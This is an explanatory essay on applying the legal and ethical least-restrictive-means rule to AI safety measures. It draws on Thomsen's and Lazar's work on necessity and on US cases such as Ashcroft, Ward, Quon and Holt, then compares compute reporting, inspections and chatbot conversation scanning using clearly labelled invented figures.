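# The least-restrictive-means rule applied to AI safety measures

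## The least-restrictive-means rule and the AI measures it is applied to

The least-restrictive-means rule is a principle of law and ethics. It requires anyone who burdens other people for a good purpose to choose, among the measures that serve that purpose, the one that restricts or intrudes on people least. Courts use the rule to review censorship and other limits on rights, and philosophers use it to judge surveillance and self-defence. It is also relevant to AI safety, where some proposals would have governments or companies watch much of what people do with powerful computers.

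*The teleological account of proportional surveillance*, by the philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen (2019), describes a case that isolates the rule. A murderer is on a killing spree in a city, and the police ask a court for permission to hide video and audio recorders in all of the city's public spaces so that they can catch her before she kills again. The court refuses because detectives have already narrowed the field to a handful of suspects, and officers can identify the killer by shadowing them. Thomsen grants that preventing more murders might be worth even surveillance on that scale. He still thinks the court is right, because the larger plan is wrong if the police can get the same result with much less harm.

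The case involves two comparisons. The first, which Thomsen calls narrow proportionality, is between the city-wide recording and no surveillance at all. The police plan passes this test because it does at least as much good as harm. The second, necessity, compares the plan with everything else the police could do, and the plan fails. Thomsen argues that necessity makes the narrow test redundant. If the alternatives include doing nothing, then a measure that beats all of them also beats doing nothing. He would keep the narrow test only as a coarse filter, because it lets officials reject a measure that does more harm than good without examining the alternatives.

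The least-restrictive-means rule is part of a broader test that lawyers call "proportionality". Prussian administrative courts developed the idea of proportionality in the late nineteenth century to limit police discretion, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later brought it into constitutional law. In the European Union's version, a court asks whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether it is suitable for achieving that aim, whether it is necessary, and whether it strikes a reasonable balance between the interests at stake. The rule is the necessity step, which requires that there be no less onerous way to achieve the aim. The European Court of Justice often combines the necessity and balance steps, depending on how much discretion it thinks a member state should have.

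The suitability test comes before the least-restrictive-means test and is easy to get wrong. Thomsen imagines a capital city that installs cameras everywhere during a period of unrest, after which crime falls moderately. Unknown to the authorities, the public mood was already improving, the cameras caused resentment, and crime would have fallen further without them. Anyone comparing crime before and after would conclude that the cameras had worked, when they had done harm. Anyone who credits an AI monitoring scheme with the absence of disasters has the same problem.

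The serial-killer case is easier than the AI cases because Thomsen stipulates that shadowing the suspects will work. He also concedes that real police officers would hardly bother asking for the grander plan. With AI, nobody can stipulate that the milder measure works, and much of the dispute is about whether it does. People can also disagree about how well it has to work. An equal-effect version of the rule requires the milder measure to work at least as well as the stricter one, while on a trade-off version a small loss of effect can be worth accepting.

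### Where the law imposes the rule

American courts apply the rule to some government measures but not others, so their cases help show what difference it makes. The rule is part of strict scrutiny, a demanding test that judges customarily use when a law restricts speech because of its content. The government must then prove that its law is the least speech-restrictive means of serving a compelling interest, according to *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators. Governments find this hard to do, but in a 2006 count of federal decisions, laws survived strict scrutiny more than 30% of the time.

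In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a federal law was probably unconstitutional under the test. The law made it a crime to post sexual material harmful to minors online for commercial purposes, but gave websites a defence if they checked their visitors' ages. The justices accepted the trial court's finding that voluntary filtering software would burden adults less than age checks and might well protect children better.

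Twenty-one years later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law even though the same alternative, filtering software on children's devices, was available. The law requires a commercial website to verify ages if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. This time the majority applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must not be substantially broader than necessary to serve an important interest. The majority accepted that filtering might work as well as age checks or better, but this test does not require a state to choose the least restrictive means. It treated the two laws differently because, in its view, the earlier one had in effect banned adults from protected material, while the Texas one only burdened their access. Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought the Texas law might well have survived strict scrutiny.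 She wanted the state to have to show that it did, because, as the Congressional Research Service put her point, this requirement keeps a government from undervaluing free expression.

The precedent behind the Texas decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989). Rock Against Racism, an antiracist group, held yearly concerts at a bandshell in New York's Central Park, and neighbours and park users complained about the noise. The city eventually required every performer there to use the city's sound equipment and technician. An appeals court struck down the requirement because it could think of less restrictive ways to control the volume. The city could have told the group's own technician to stay below a set level, installed a volume-limiting device, or, as a last resort, cut the power.

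The Supreme Court reversed. The majority held that a rule about the time, place or manner of speech must be "narrowly tailored" but need not be the least restrictive means. The rule meets this standard if the government would achieve its goal less effectively without it and it is not substantially broader than necessary. The majority's impatience with the list of alternatives is easier to understand given that the city had already tried or considered milder measures. It had tried volume limits in 1984, and the group had exceeded them for long stretches despite repeated warnings. When the city finally cut the power, the audience became abusive. City officials had also considered a fixed decibel limit for all performers but dropped it because the same level affects listeners differently depending on air temperature, foliage and the size of the crowd.

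Justice Marshall, joined by two colleagues, objected that the majority's test would uphold a restriction that advances the government's goal only slightly, because the test ignores the extra burden on speech. Under that test, he argued, a city could ban handbills because nothing else works as well against litter. The Court had struck down such a ban in 1939, reasoning that the city could punish the people who litter.

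A week after *Ward*, the U.S. Supreme Court took the same approach to commercial speech in *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989). Campus police at a New York state university had arrested a saleswoman who was demonstrating housewares in a student's dormitory room, under a rule that kept private businesses off university premises. Students sued. The Court held that a restriction on commercial speech needs a reasonable, but not perfect, "fit" between ends and means, and sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the ban itself was valid. Justice Scalia's opinion leaves more room for milder alternatives than its holding suggests. He observed that almost all the commercial-speech restrictions the Court had struck down were substantially excessive and had ignored far less restrictive means. A government may therefore still lose under *Fox* if it passes over a far less restrictive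 option, though it is safe if the alternative is only slightly less restrictive.

Search law is the closest match to AI monitoring, and there too the U.S. Supreme Court has generally refused to impose the rule. In *Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a California police department had issued its officers pagers with a monthly limit of 25,000 characters, and some officers kept exceeding it. The chief wanted to know whether the limit was too low for police work, so he obtained two months of message transcripts for two officers. He learned that many of Sergeant Jeff Quon's messages were personal and some were sexually explicit. Of the 456 messages Quon sent or received during working hours in August 2002, at most 57 concerned work.

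An appeals court found the search of Quon's messages unreasonable because the chief had simple alternatives. He could have warned Quon that he would review the next month's messages, asked Quon to count the characters himself, or let Quon black out the personal messages first. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected that reasoning. They noted that the Court had "repeatedly refused" to hold that only the least intrusive practicable search is reasonable, because judges looking back at an official's decision can almost always imagine an alternative, and a rule based on such hindsight could block nearly every search. The justices still considered how intrusive the search was, pointing out that the chief had asked for only two months of transcripts and that an investigator later removed the messages Quon had sent off duty.

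The chief needed only a number from those transcripts. Quon could have supplied it without anyone reading his messages, but he had a strong incentive to miscount. When AI regulators let companies report their own totals, the companies likewise keep their records private but have an incentive to misreport.

These cases leave the rule's legal reach over AI safety measures in the United States rather uncertain. A law that restricted a model's output because of its content might well face strict scrutiny. A licensing or reporting duty for developers looks more like regulation of conduct, and the Congressional Research Service says it is an open question which test applies to conduct-focused laws. In 2025 one federal appeals court reviewed a licensing scheme for online auctioneers under the weakest test available, which requires only a reasonable relation to a legitimate interest. Legislatures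 can also adopt the rule by statute, as Montana's has for restrictions on computing. Constitutional tests bind governments, so they do not by themselves stop a private company from reading its customers' conversations. Thomsen's argument applies to companies too, because if it is wrong for a government to watch a whole city when watching five people would do, it is wrong for a company as well.

### What AI safety measures try to find out

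An AI model is a large set of numbers, called model weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Engineers set the weights in a training run, in which computers feed the model large amounts of text or other data and gradually adjust the weights until the outputs improve. A large run can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The size of a run is usually given in compute, the number of operations the chips perform. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights and enough hardware can use the model, and can often retrain it to remove the developer's safeguards. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Developers who do not own enough chips to train one rent chips from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centres and sells time on its machines.

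Much of AI safety policy is meant to gather information about how AI models are trained and used. Officials want to know who is training which models, because they cannot ask an unknown developer for safety tests. They want to know how large a training run is, because its size gives a rough early indication of what the model may be able to do. They want to know what a finished model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Once the model is in use, they or the company that runs it want to know who is misusing it.

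Pervasive monitoring, the continuous observation of the contents of most people's or firms' AI activity without prior suspicion, is the natural first proposal because it seems able to address all of these at once. Thomsen's detectives had a handful of suspects, but a regulator worried about a secret training run, or about the first person to get useful advice on a pathogen from a chatbot, starts with none. Chips that train a dangerous model can equally well run a climate simulation, and a question about a virus may come from a nursing student. Metadata, such as the time and size of a job and the name on the account, will often fail to separate dangerous activity from harmless activity where the contents would. A customer's code already sits on the cloud provider's machines, and a user's questions pass through the chatbot company's servers, so a government could order firms to keep and search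 what they already hold.

The same records contain trade secrets, unpublished research and private conversations, nearly all of them belonging to people who have done nothing wrong. That is the intrusion the rule tells officials to avoid if they can, and researchers and policymakers have put forward four families of milder measure:

- Aggregate reporting has companies disclose totals, categories or summaries in place of individual records.
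- Zero-knowledge proofs are cryptographic proofs that let a developer show that a statement about its model or training run is true while revealing nothing else.
- Attested hardware relies on chips that issue signed statements about their own state, such as which software they are running.
- Structured access lets people use an AI capability under set conditions without handing them the model itself.

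Whether less restrictive measures can replace pervasive monitoring is largely a technical question, and the answer may differ for each fact officials want to learn. For instance, a proof of a training run's size does not help officials find a developer who never provides one.

The other question is whether the duty to prefer milder measures still holds when the stakes are existential, meaning that a failure could kill all or nearly all of humanity or permanently ruin its future. Suppose Thomsen's killer threatened everyone alive. If shadowing the suspects were certain to catch her, the court would still have no reason to allow recorders across the whole city. The police would have a much better argument for the recorders if shadowing might fail, and advocates of heavy AI monitoring can make the same kind of argument.

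## How effective a milder measure must be

Thomsen's court could insist on the milder plan because following the suspects would catch the killer as surely as filming the whole city. Real alternatives seldom work as well as the measure they would replace. Thomas Hurka points out in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008) that the alternatives to a war often achieve only part of what the war would achieve, and sometimes have dangers of their own. Anyone who applies the least-restrictive-means rule therefore has to decide how much less effective a milder measure can be and still count as an alternative.

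The equal-effect version of the rule excludes a strict measure only if some available measure intrudes less and reduces the risk at least as much. The trade-off version excludes a strict measure if some available measure intrudes less and the strict measure's extra reduction in risk is too small to justify its extra intrusion. The trade-off version excludes everything that the equal-effect version excludes, because a strict measure that works no better than a milder one has no extra reduction in risk to justify its extra intrusion. It also excludes some measures that the equal-effect version allows.

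Official statements of the rule tend to count a milder measure only if it would be equally effective. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock et al., 2026) explains that European Union law treats a measure as necessary if no milder one would be equally effective. The laws of war are slightly looser. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, commanders who can choose between targets of similar military value must pick the one that endangers civilians least.

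### Lazar's case for the trade-off version

In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Seth Lazar (2012) argues that requiring a milder measure to be equally effective gives the wrong answer even when someone is fighting for his life. Suppose a defender has a 0.9 chance of saving himself if he shoots his attacker dead, and a 0.85 chance if he disarms her, which would break her rib. The equal-effect version of the rule lets him kill her for an extra 0.05 chance of saving himself. Lazar accepts that a defender can give his attacker's interests less weight than his own, but he thinks it implausible to give them that little.

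One fix is to require the milder measure to be similarly effective, as the Geneva protocol does. Lazar considers this an improvement, but any cutoff for "similar" brings back the same problem. If "similar" meant within 0.05, the defender would have to try disarming an attacker if disarming had a 0.85 chance of working, but could kill her if disarming had a 0.84 chance. Ignoring effectiveness would be worse, because the defender would have to try disarming her even if it had only a 0.1 chance of working.

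Lazar concludes that the rule has to compare harm and effectiveness together. On his condition, a defensive harm is unnecessary if a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would judge that a less harmful alternative exists and that the extra protection for the threat's victims does not justify the extra risk of harm. Each part of this condition matters when the harm is surveillance.

The rule counts what Lazar calls "morally weighted" harm to everyone, not only to the attacker. Suppose a defender could stop an attacker equally well by shooting her in the arm or the leg, but the shot at her leg might hit a bystander. That shot would be unnecessary even if the defender were saving ten people and the danger to the bystander were proportionate. The attacker's interests count for less because she poses a threat, but the bystander's interests keep their full weight. Most of the people whose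 conversations or code a monitoring scheme would expose are bystanders in this sense, so officials cannot discount their privacy just because someone else may be dangerous.

The condition compares risks of harm, judged on the available evidence. Lazar imagines a defender who shoots an attacker because he does not know, and could not be expected to know, that a hidden button under his desk would raise a barrier between them. Lazar thinks the shooting was necessary. There is almost always a way to stop an attacker without killing her, even if the defender does not know of it, so a rule that counted facts unknown to the defender would forbid nearly all lethal self-defence.

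Thomsen prefers to judge surveillance by the facts, though he does not think his main conclusions depend on this. He holds that if the police watch a woman whose strange behaviour turns out to be innocent, the surveillance was disproportionate but the police are not to blame. If officials read the contents of training runs because nobody had yet worked out a cryptographic proof that would have given them the same information, they would satisfy Lazar's condition, but Thomsen would say that they acted wrongly, though blamelessly. Both views would require the officials to reconsider once the proof became available.

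The available alternatives also depend on who is acting. Lazar describes three people who each face an attacker. Alone, each can survive only by killing, but together they could subdue all three attackers without killing anyone. Similarly, a single AI company might have no milder option even when the industry as a whole has one. A chatbot company that sees only its own users might need to read many conversations to spot someone who spreads a dangerous project across several services. If companies could warn one another about suspicious accounts, they might need to read far fewer.

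The last part of the condition compares the options. Lazar writes each option as a pair of numbers, the harm it inflicts followed by the harm it averts. Compared with an option of [10, 10], an option of [15, 14] inflicts five more units of harm but averts only four more. One unit of harm serves no purpose, so the second option fails the condition. He regards this as the ordinary idea of necessity applied to options that differ in effectiveness, because in both cases the objection is to harm that achieves nothing worthwhile.

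Nobody has such units for real options. Lazar calls the comparison an "unstructured tradeoff" and gives no rate at which a defender should exchange one kind of harm for another. The equal-effect version's main practical advantage is that it needs no such rate. A court using it needs to know only which of two measures intrudes less and which works better, while a court using the trade-off version must also decide by how much, and whether the difference is worth it. The equal-effect version also lets a legislature choose how much safety it wants, while the trade-off version lets a judge tell it to accept a little more danger. These are good reasons for judges to hesitate before using the trade-off version, but weaker ones for a legislature or a company deciding what to do in the first place, since making such trade-offs is already part of its job.

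Lazar's condition can permit more than one measure. A defender may choose a milder, less effective option if its harms are justified, even when a harsher option would also have been permissible. Thomsen is stricter because he requires the option with the best balance of good over bad. If reading everyone's data had the best balance, a government that chose something milder would be acting wrongly on Thomsen's account but not on Lazar's. Lazar's leniency is easier to accept when a defender risks his own life than when a regulator risks other people's lives.

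### Whether necessity absorbs proportionality

Thomsen's claim that necessity makes a separate proportionality test redundant holds only under the trade-off version of the rule. Under the equal-effect version, an alternative must work at least as well as the measure under review. Doing nothing fails that requirement unless the measure is useless, so the necessity step never compares a useful measure with doing nothing. A city could film every street to catch one litterer if no milder method would catch him, and only a separate proportionality test would rule this out. The trade-off version also counts less effective options as alternatives, including doing nothing, so its necessity step does make that comparison.

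Lazar showed in 2012 that necessity entails proportionality whenever at least one proportionate option exists. If option 1 is disproportionate, the harm it inflicts (HI₁) is greater than the harm it averts (HA₁). If option 2 is milder and proportionate, HI₂ is no greater than HA₂. Therefore, HI₁ − HI₂ is greater than HA₁ − HA₂. Moving from the milder option to the harsher one adds more harm than it averts, so the harsher option is unnecessary.

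Lazar nevertheless kept proportionality as a separate requirement, because of cases where every option is disproportionate. In his example, a woman is about to break the wrist of a man standing on a pressure pad. If he keeps his foot still, a dart will kill her. If he lifts it, a different dart will put her in hospital for a year. Either dart would save his wrist. Lifting his foot is necessary, since it is the less harmful of his two options, but a year in hospital is far out of proportion to a broken wrist. Lazar concludes that the man should lift his foot as the lesser evil but cannot call it self-defence.

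Thomsen, writing seven years later, replies that lifting the foot does not harm the attacker, because her only alternative was death. He compares this to a case where a man ducks and a falling rock hits his attacker, putting her in hospital but also knocking her out of the path of a log that would have killed her. It would be odd to say he harmed her by ducking. Thomsen also quotes a 2017 article in which Lazar himself accepted that a broader necessity test "would subsume proportionality".

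The disagreement has little bearing on AI monitoring, because a government can nearly always decline to monitor, which is a proportionate option. Lazar's distinction still helps to rank mistakes. An unnecessary but proportionate scheme is better than no scheme, but one that is also disproportionate leaves people worse off than if the government had accepted the danger.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that without any safety measure the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1.00% a year. If cloud providers report metadata about large computing jobs, the chance falls to 0.40%. If officials read the contents of every job, it falls to 0.38%.

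| Measure | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Reduction compared with no measure | Reduction compared with metadata reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 1.00% | – | – |
| Providers report metadata | 0.40% | 0.60 points | – |
| Officials read all contents | 0.38% | 0.62 points | 0.02 points |

The equal-effect version of the rule permits officials to read everything, because metadata reports leave slightly more risk and so do not count as an alternative. This is true however small the added risk is and however much less the reports intrude.

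Under the trade-off version, the question is whether cutting the yearly risk of catastrophe by a further 0.02 percentage points, or one chance in 5,000, justifies reading everything instead of only reporting metadata. It could, depending on how bad the catastrophe would be and how much worse it is to have officials read one's work than to have a provider report its size and timing. This version rightly counts only the additional reduction in favor of reading everything, since metadata reports already deliver about 97% of the total.

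European Union law has a separate balance step after necessity, but taken literally, that step may not fix the problem with the equal-effect version. Mougán and colleagues describe a measure as balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. A court applying this literally would weigh the whole burden of reading everything against the whole reduction of 0.62 points, and the scheme might well pass. To catch the problem, the court would have to measure the benefit from 0.40%, the level that metadata reports achieve, instead of from 1.00%, which would amount to applying the trade-off version.

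### Who must prove what

No regulator has figures like these. Suppose experts could say only that the yearly risk is between 0.2% and 0.6% under either measure. Nobody could then tell whether metadata reports work as well as reading everything, so the outcome would depend on who has the burden of proof. The government could not read the contents if it had to prove that the reports work less well, but it could if its critics had to prove that they work equally well.

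This is roughly what happened in the Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the case about age checks and filtering software. The five justices in the majority used the equal-effect version, under which a law of this kind fails if a less restrictive alternative would be "at least as effective". The government had to prove that filters were less effective than the law, and showing that filters had flaws or that the law would do some good was not enough. The trial court had noted that nobody had presented evidence on how often filters blocked too much or too little, and this counted against the government because it had the burden of proof.

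The majority had some evidence that filters were more effective. One witness had estimated that 40% of the harmful material came from overseas, where a filter could block it but the law would not reach it. A commission set up by Congress gave filters effectiveness scores of 7.4 and 6.5, depending on where they ran, against 5.9 and 5.5 for two kinds of age check. The decision was formally provisional, because the Court left a preliminary injunction in place and sent the case back for trial. The trial court's findings were five years old, and the government could still try to prove its point with newer facts. *Less restrictive but equally effective alternatives* (2004), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, expressed doubt that more fact-finding would satisfy the majority.

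Justice Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the majority should have compared filters alone with filters plus age checks, because filters were already on sale when Congress acted and children were still seeing pornography. He wanted to ask how much the checks added and how much they burdened adults. The majority answered that almost any restriction adds something to what already exists, so a test that asked only about that would justify almost anything. Breyer replied that his test also required a court to consider burdens and alternatives. His approach is close to the trade-off version, although he would have upheld the law because he thought the checks added a lot and burdened adults only modestly.

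The same dispute could arise over AI. Officials might argue that reading contents supplements metadata reports, so the reports are not an alternative to it. Under the equal-effect version, this argument would nearly always succeed, because two measures together usually do at least slightly better than one. It makes no difference under the trade-off version. In the invented example, reading everything adds 0.02 points however officials describe it.

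Breyer also objected that the majority had asked for too much proof. He observed that, with enough money, the government could give every family a computer with a filter already installed and train parents to use it. In his view, a court cannot reasonably expect a government to disprove the existence of "magic solutions" that would solve any problem equally well with less restriction. Critics of AI monitoring could similarly point to cryptographic tools that might work if someone spent enough on developing them, and a government could not disprove that claim.

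The Supreme Court's *Holt v. Hobbs* (2015) suggests how to place the burden of proof on the government without requiring it to prove the impossible. Gregory Holt, a Muslim prisoner in Arkansas, wanted to grow a half-inch beard for religious reasons, and the prison refused. Under the federal statute that protects prisoners' religious practice, Holt first had to show that his belief was sincere and that the ban substantially burdened it. The prison then had to prove that the ban was the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest, and all nine justices held that it had failed to do so.

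The prison worried that prisoners might hide razors or drugs in their beards, or shave to change their appearance. Its witnesses could not name a case in which anyone had hidden contraband in a half-inch beard. The justices saw no reason why guards could not search Holt's beard, as they already searched prisoners' hair and clothing, or have him run a comb through it. The prison could also photograph him with and without the beard, so that he could not disguise himself by shaving. It already allowed quarter-inch beards for prisoners with skin conditions, and most states and the federal government let prisoners grow half-inch beards. The lower courts had deferred to the prison's expertise, but the Supreme Court said that they should respect that expertise and could not accept the officials' "mere say-so".

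Justice Sotomayor joined the opinion and added two limits. Officials have to refute only the alternatives that the challenger raises, not every conceivable one. Courts should defer to officials who give a plausible explanation and support it with whatever evidence is reasonably available. Under her reading, a government would have to answer a critic who named a particular alternative and could point to places that used it.

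The outcome of *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) depended on how much Texas had to prove to defend its age-check law. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. The judge found that Texas had not shown the law was the least restrictive means, since the state could instead encourage parents to install filters. The appeals court asked only whether the law was rationally related to a legitimate interest, and lifted the block. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three under intermediate scrutiny, so Texas did not have to show that filters would work less well than age checks.

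The majority chose the lower standard for three reasons. It feared that strict scrutiny would threaten shops' long-standing identity checks for sexual material. It regarded the federal law in *Ashcroft* as a ban because a website that did check ages could still be prosecuted and would have to prove the checks in its defence, whereas Texas must prove that a website failed to check. And both sides in *Ashcroft* had agreed in 2004 that strict scrutiny applied, so the justices did not have to decide the point. *Paxton* therefore leaves the heavy burden of *Ashcroft* in place for laws that suppress protected speech outright, but it does not help a challenger who can show only that a milder measure might do as well.

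Most AI safety measures lack even the kind of evidence available in the filtering cases. Since August 2025, the European Union has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. Mougán and colleagues report that regulators have no established method for deciding when demanding an evaluation is proportionate. EU law gives regulators some discretion where the judgment is complex and a court would be no better placed to make it afterwards. When nobody can measure the effects, this discretion leaves the company with much of the burden, because it must show that the regulator was clearly wrong.

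Experience will not fill the gap quickly, because catastrophes are rare. Arkansas could look at other prisons because smuggling and escapes are common enough to count. With the invented figures, a decade without a catastrophe is about 90% likely if nobody does anything and about 96% likely under either monitoring scheme, so ten quiet years in a country that relied on metadata reports would provide very little evidence of whether the reports worked. Regulators could learn more by testing parts of the system. They could pay a team to disguise a large training run as ordinary computing and record how often the metadata reveals it. A government could show a court the results, and it would have a poor excuse for lacking evidence if it had declined to run such tests.

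Sotomayor's reading of *Holt* seems the most workable starting point for AI, because officials must provide the evidence they can reasonably get and answer only alternatives that someone has proposed. It also fits Lazar's condition that a defender be judged by the evidence available to him. Arkansas ran its own prisons, so it could easily learn what its guards had found in prisoners' hair. However, a regulator that has to show that metadata reports miss too much would need the cloud providers' records of past misuse, and providers who object to stricter monitoring have little reason to volunteer them. A legislature that puts the burden of proof on the regulator would also have to give it the power to obtain those records.

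## What makes one measure more intrusive than another

Applying either version of the least-restrictive-means rule requires knowing which of two measures intrudes less. This is easy when one measure does everything the other does and more. For example, police who film a whole city also film the few suspects whom detectives would otherwise have followed. But the alternatives usually differ in kind, and ranking them requires some account of what makes surveillance bad.

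The best-known accounts are lists, and Thomsen quotes two of them. The philosopher Kevin Macnish counts twelve harms, including violations of privacy, stereotyping, loss of trust, abuse of power, and the "chilling effect" that keeps people from saying or doing lawful things. The legal scholar Daniel Solove is more concerned with what happens to data after it is collected. His list includes aggregation (combining scattered facts about a person), insecurity (careless storage), secondary use (using information for a new purpose without consent) and exclusion (not letting people know what data others hold about them).

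Thomsen finds both lists insightful but "problematically ad hoc". It is unclear what connects the items, so a reader cannot tell whether a list is complete or whether everything on it belongs there. Counting the items also doesn't show which scheme is better, because a scheme with four of Macnish's harms may be better than a scheme with one. Thomsen would trace every item back to something valuable in itself, such as people's well-being. He looks for effects from the act of watching, the information it yields, and the way people behave because they think someone is watching. In principle, this allows the harms to be compared on one scale, but in practice nobody knows, for example, how much well-being a researcher loses by deciding not to ask a chatbot about anthrax.

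### Seven dimensions of intrusion

Officials usually know more about a measure's design than about its effect on anyone's well-being, so they can more easily compare the design features that make these harms more likely or worse. At least seven such features matter for AI.

Contents usually reveal more than metadata, but the gap can be small. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, interviewed British officials, police and lawyers about automated analysis of personal data. They report an argument that metadata can be as intrusive as contents once an analyst combines it with other techniques. Intrusiveness also depends on the subject matter. One interviewee pointed out that processing a set of medical records is far more intrusive than processing the electoral register.

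A measure can cover everyone or only suspects. British agencies distinguish targeted intrusion, on people of interest, from collateral intrusion, on everyone else whose data they pick up. Lazar's argument about bystanders suggests that collateral intrusion needs the stronger justification. Janjeva and colleagues write that some would argue the reverse, because analysts study a target closely and discard most bulk data with little or no analysis.

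A measure is more intrusive if its data can be traced to a particular person. Removing names from a conversation does little to prevent this if the user has mentioned her employer, her town and her illness. Summaries that merge many people's conversations remove more identifying detail. Intrusiveness also depends on who sees the data. A company's safety team, a competitor and the police can use the same file in very different ways. For example, only the police can arrest someone because of what it contains.

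The remaining three dimensions concern the future. The longer an organisation keeps data, the more time there is for a leak. A tool built for one purpose may later be used for others. For example, OpenAI has developed a way for ChatGPT to recognise risks of self-harm and harm to others that become clear only over time, and it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Some capabilities are also much harder to withdraw than others. A government can more easily stop sending inspectors than recall every copy of a database.

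### When the dimensions conflict

Suppose a government wants to know whether anyone is training a dangerous model, and could find out equally well through either of two hypothetical measures. In the first, cloud providers report every customer's large computing jobs to a registry under a customer number. The second is an inspection of the five developers most likely to be training such a model.

| Dimension | Registry | Inspection |
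|---|---|---|
| Contents or metadata | Metadata | Code and training data |
| Coverage | Every customer with large jobs | Five developers |
| Names | Known only to the cloud provider | Known to the inspectors |
| Who sees the data | Any official with access | A few inspectors |
| Retention | Ten years | Inspectors take nothing away |
| Other possible uses | Tax and trade enforcement, among others | Few |
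| Withdrawal | Hard, because copies survive | Easy, because visits can stop |

The registry is less intrusive on contents and names, and inspection is less intrusive on the other five rows. A single row can outweigh the rest, so counting rows doesn't show which measure is less intrusive overall. A developer whose code is its most valuable secret might accept ten years of metadata reports to keep inspectors out. A university laboratory that rents a large cluster twice a year would rather the government inspected the five developers and left it alone.

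This weakens the main practical advantage of the equal-effect version of the rule, which is that a court has to know only which measure intrudes less. Here, that question may have no answer. The same problem arises if a chatbot company offers to check its users' identities so that it can read fewer of their conversations.

Some comparisons remain easy. If the registry worked just as well with two years of records as with ten, the shorter period would be less intrusive in one respect and no worse in any other. The rule can justify trimming a scheme in this way without anyone weighing one kind of burden against another. But whoever chooses between the registry and inspection has to decide which burdens matter more, and ought to defend that decision openly.

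Janjeva and colleagues considered whether agencies could replace decisions about intrusiveness with numerical scores. The lawyers they interviewed were generally the most wary. Interviewees feared that scores would create "false confidence" in cases near the middle, and one pointed out that several techniques used together can be more intrusive than the sum of their separate scores suggests. Janjeva and colleagues instead proposed a list of questions that officials should answer about a system, with no formula for combining the answers.

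### Scans that no human reads

OpenAI uses software to scan conversations with ChatGPT. Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism that the company disclosed this in August 2025, in the middle of a long post about mental health, and that many people were angry. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process. The software analyses what users write and how they behave. If it flags a conversation or an account, trained staff read the conversation in context, under rules on access and confidentiality. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not spelled out a target, a method and a time.

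Most conversations never reach the human reviewers, and people disagree about whether the software that screens them intrudes on the users. One government lawyer told Janjeva and colleagues that selection by machine does invade privacy, but thought it important that it does so at first without "being apparent to human consciousness". Others hold that collecting, storing and processing the data is itself the intrusion, whether a person or a machine does it.

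England's Court of Appeal came close to the lawyer's view in a 2020 case about live facial recognition. A man named Bridges had complained about South Wales Police, whose cameras compared the faces of passers-by with those of people the police were looking for. The court thought the effect on Bridges was negligible. It did not accept that scanning many other people too made that effect weightier, saying that this was "not a question of simple multiplication". Critics reply that such a system places a whole crowd under surveillance, which a court will miss if it considers one complainant at a time.

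The court's reasoning is less persuasive for conversations than for faces, as Thomsen's three places to look for effects help to show. If the software finds nothing and keeps nothing, nobody gains information about innocent users that could be misused. Users may still behave differently, because they know their conversations are being scanned but not what would trigger the software. A virologist might stop asking ordinary questions about her work. A company could prevent this by scanning in secret, but then users could not object or correct a mistake, which is the harm Solove calls exclusion. Users also run some risk that a person will read their conversations.

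### How many innocent people a scan would flag

That risk depends heavily on how rare dangerous users are. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chatbot has a billion users and one in a million is dangerous. A scanner flags 99% of the dangerous users and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous users | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | about 1,000,000 |
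| Missed or left alone | 10 | about 999,000,000 |

Only about one flagged user in a thousand is dangerous. Making the scanner more sensitive would hardly change this, because it could catch only ten more dangerous users and the million false alarms would remain. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in a million.

Human reviewers can keep most of these mistakes from reaching the police. If they were as accurate as the scanner and their errors were unrelated to its errors, they would report about 980 dangerous users and 1,000 harmless ones. But they would have to read the conversations of a million harmless people, who would bear the same intrusion as if the company had put them under human surveillance. No one would read the conversations of the other 99.9% of harmless users.

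Repeated scans increase the intrusion on harmless users. If the company scanned every month and the scanner erred at random, a harmless user would have about an 11% chance of someone reading her conversations within ten years. But real errors would keep falling on virologists, crime novelists and people who vent their anger to a chatbot, so the burden would be very uneven.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It did not disclose how many conversations or users these came from, how many led to charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters, so outsiders cannot work out these figures. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not said which statistics it will include. The most useful statistic would be the number of conversations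 that staff read and then dismissed.

The known cases show that referring a user to law enforcement may prevent violence but can also lead to the user's detention. In March 2026 a Florida man repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend and described waiting for her in a car park. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and the man later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to Park (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. Another referral led to the arrest of a Brazilian farmer, who spent 54 days in custody. The authorities accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

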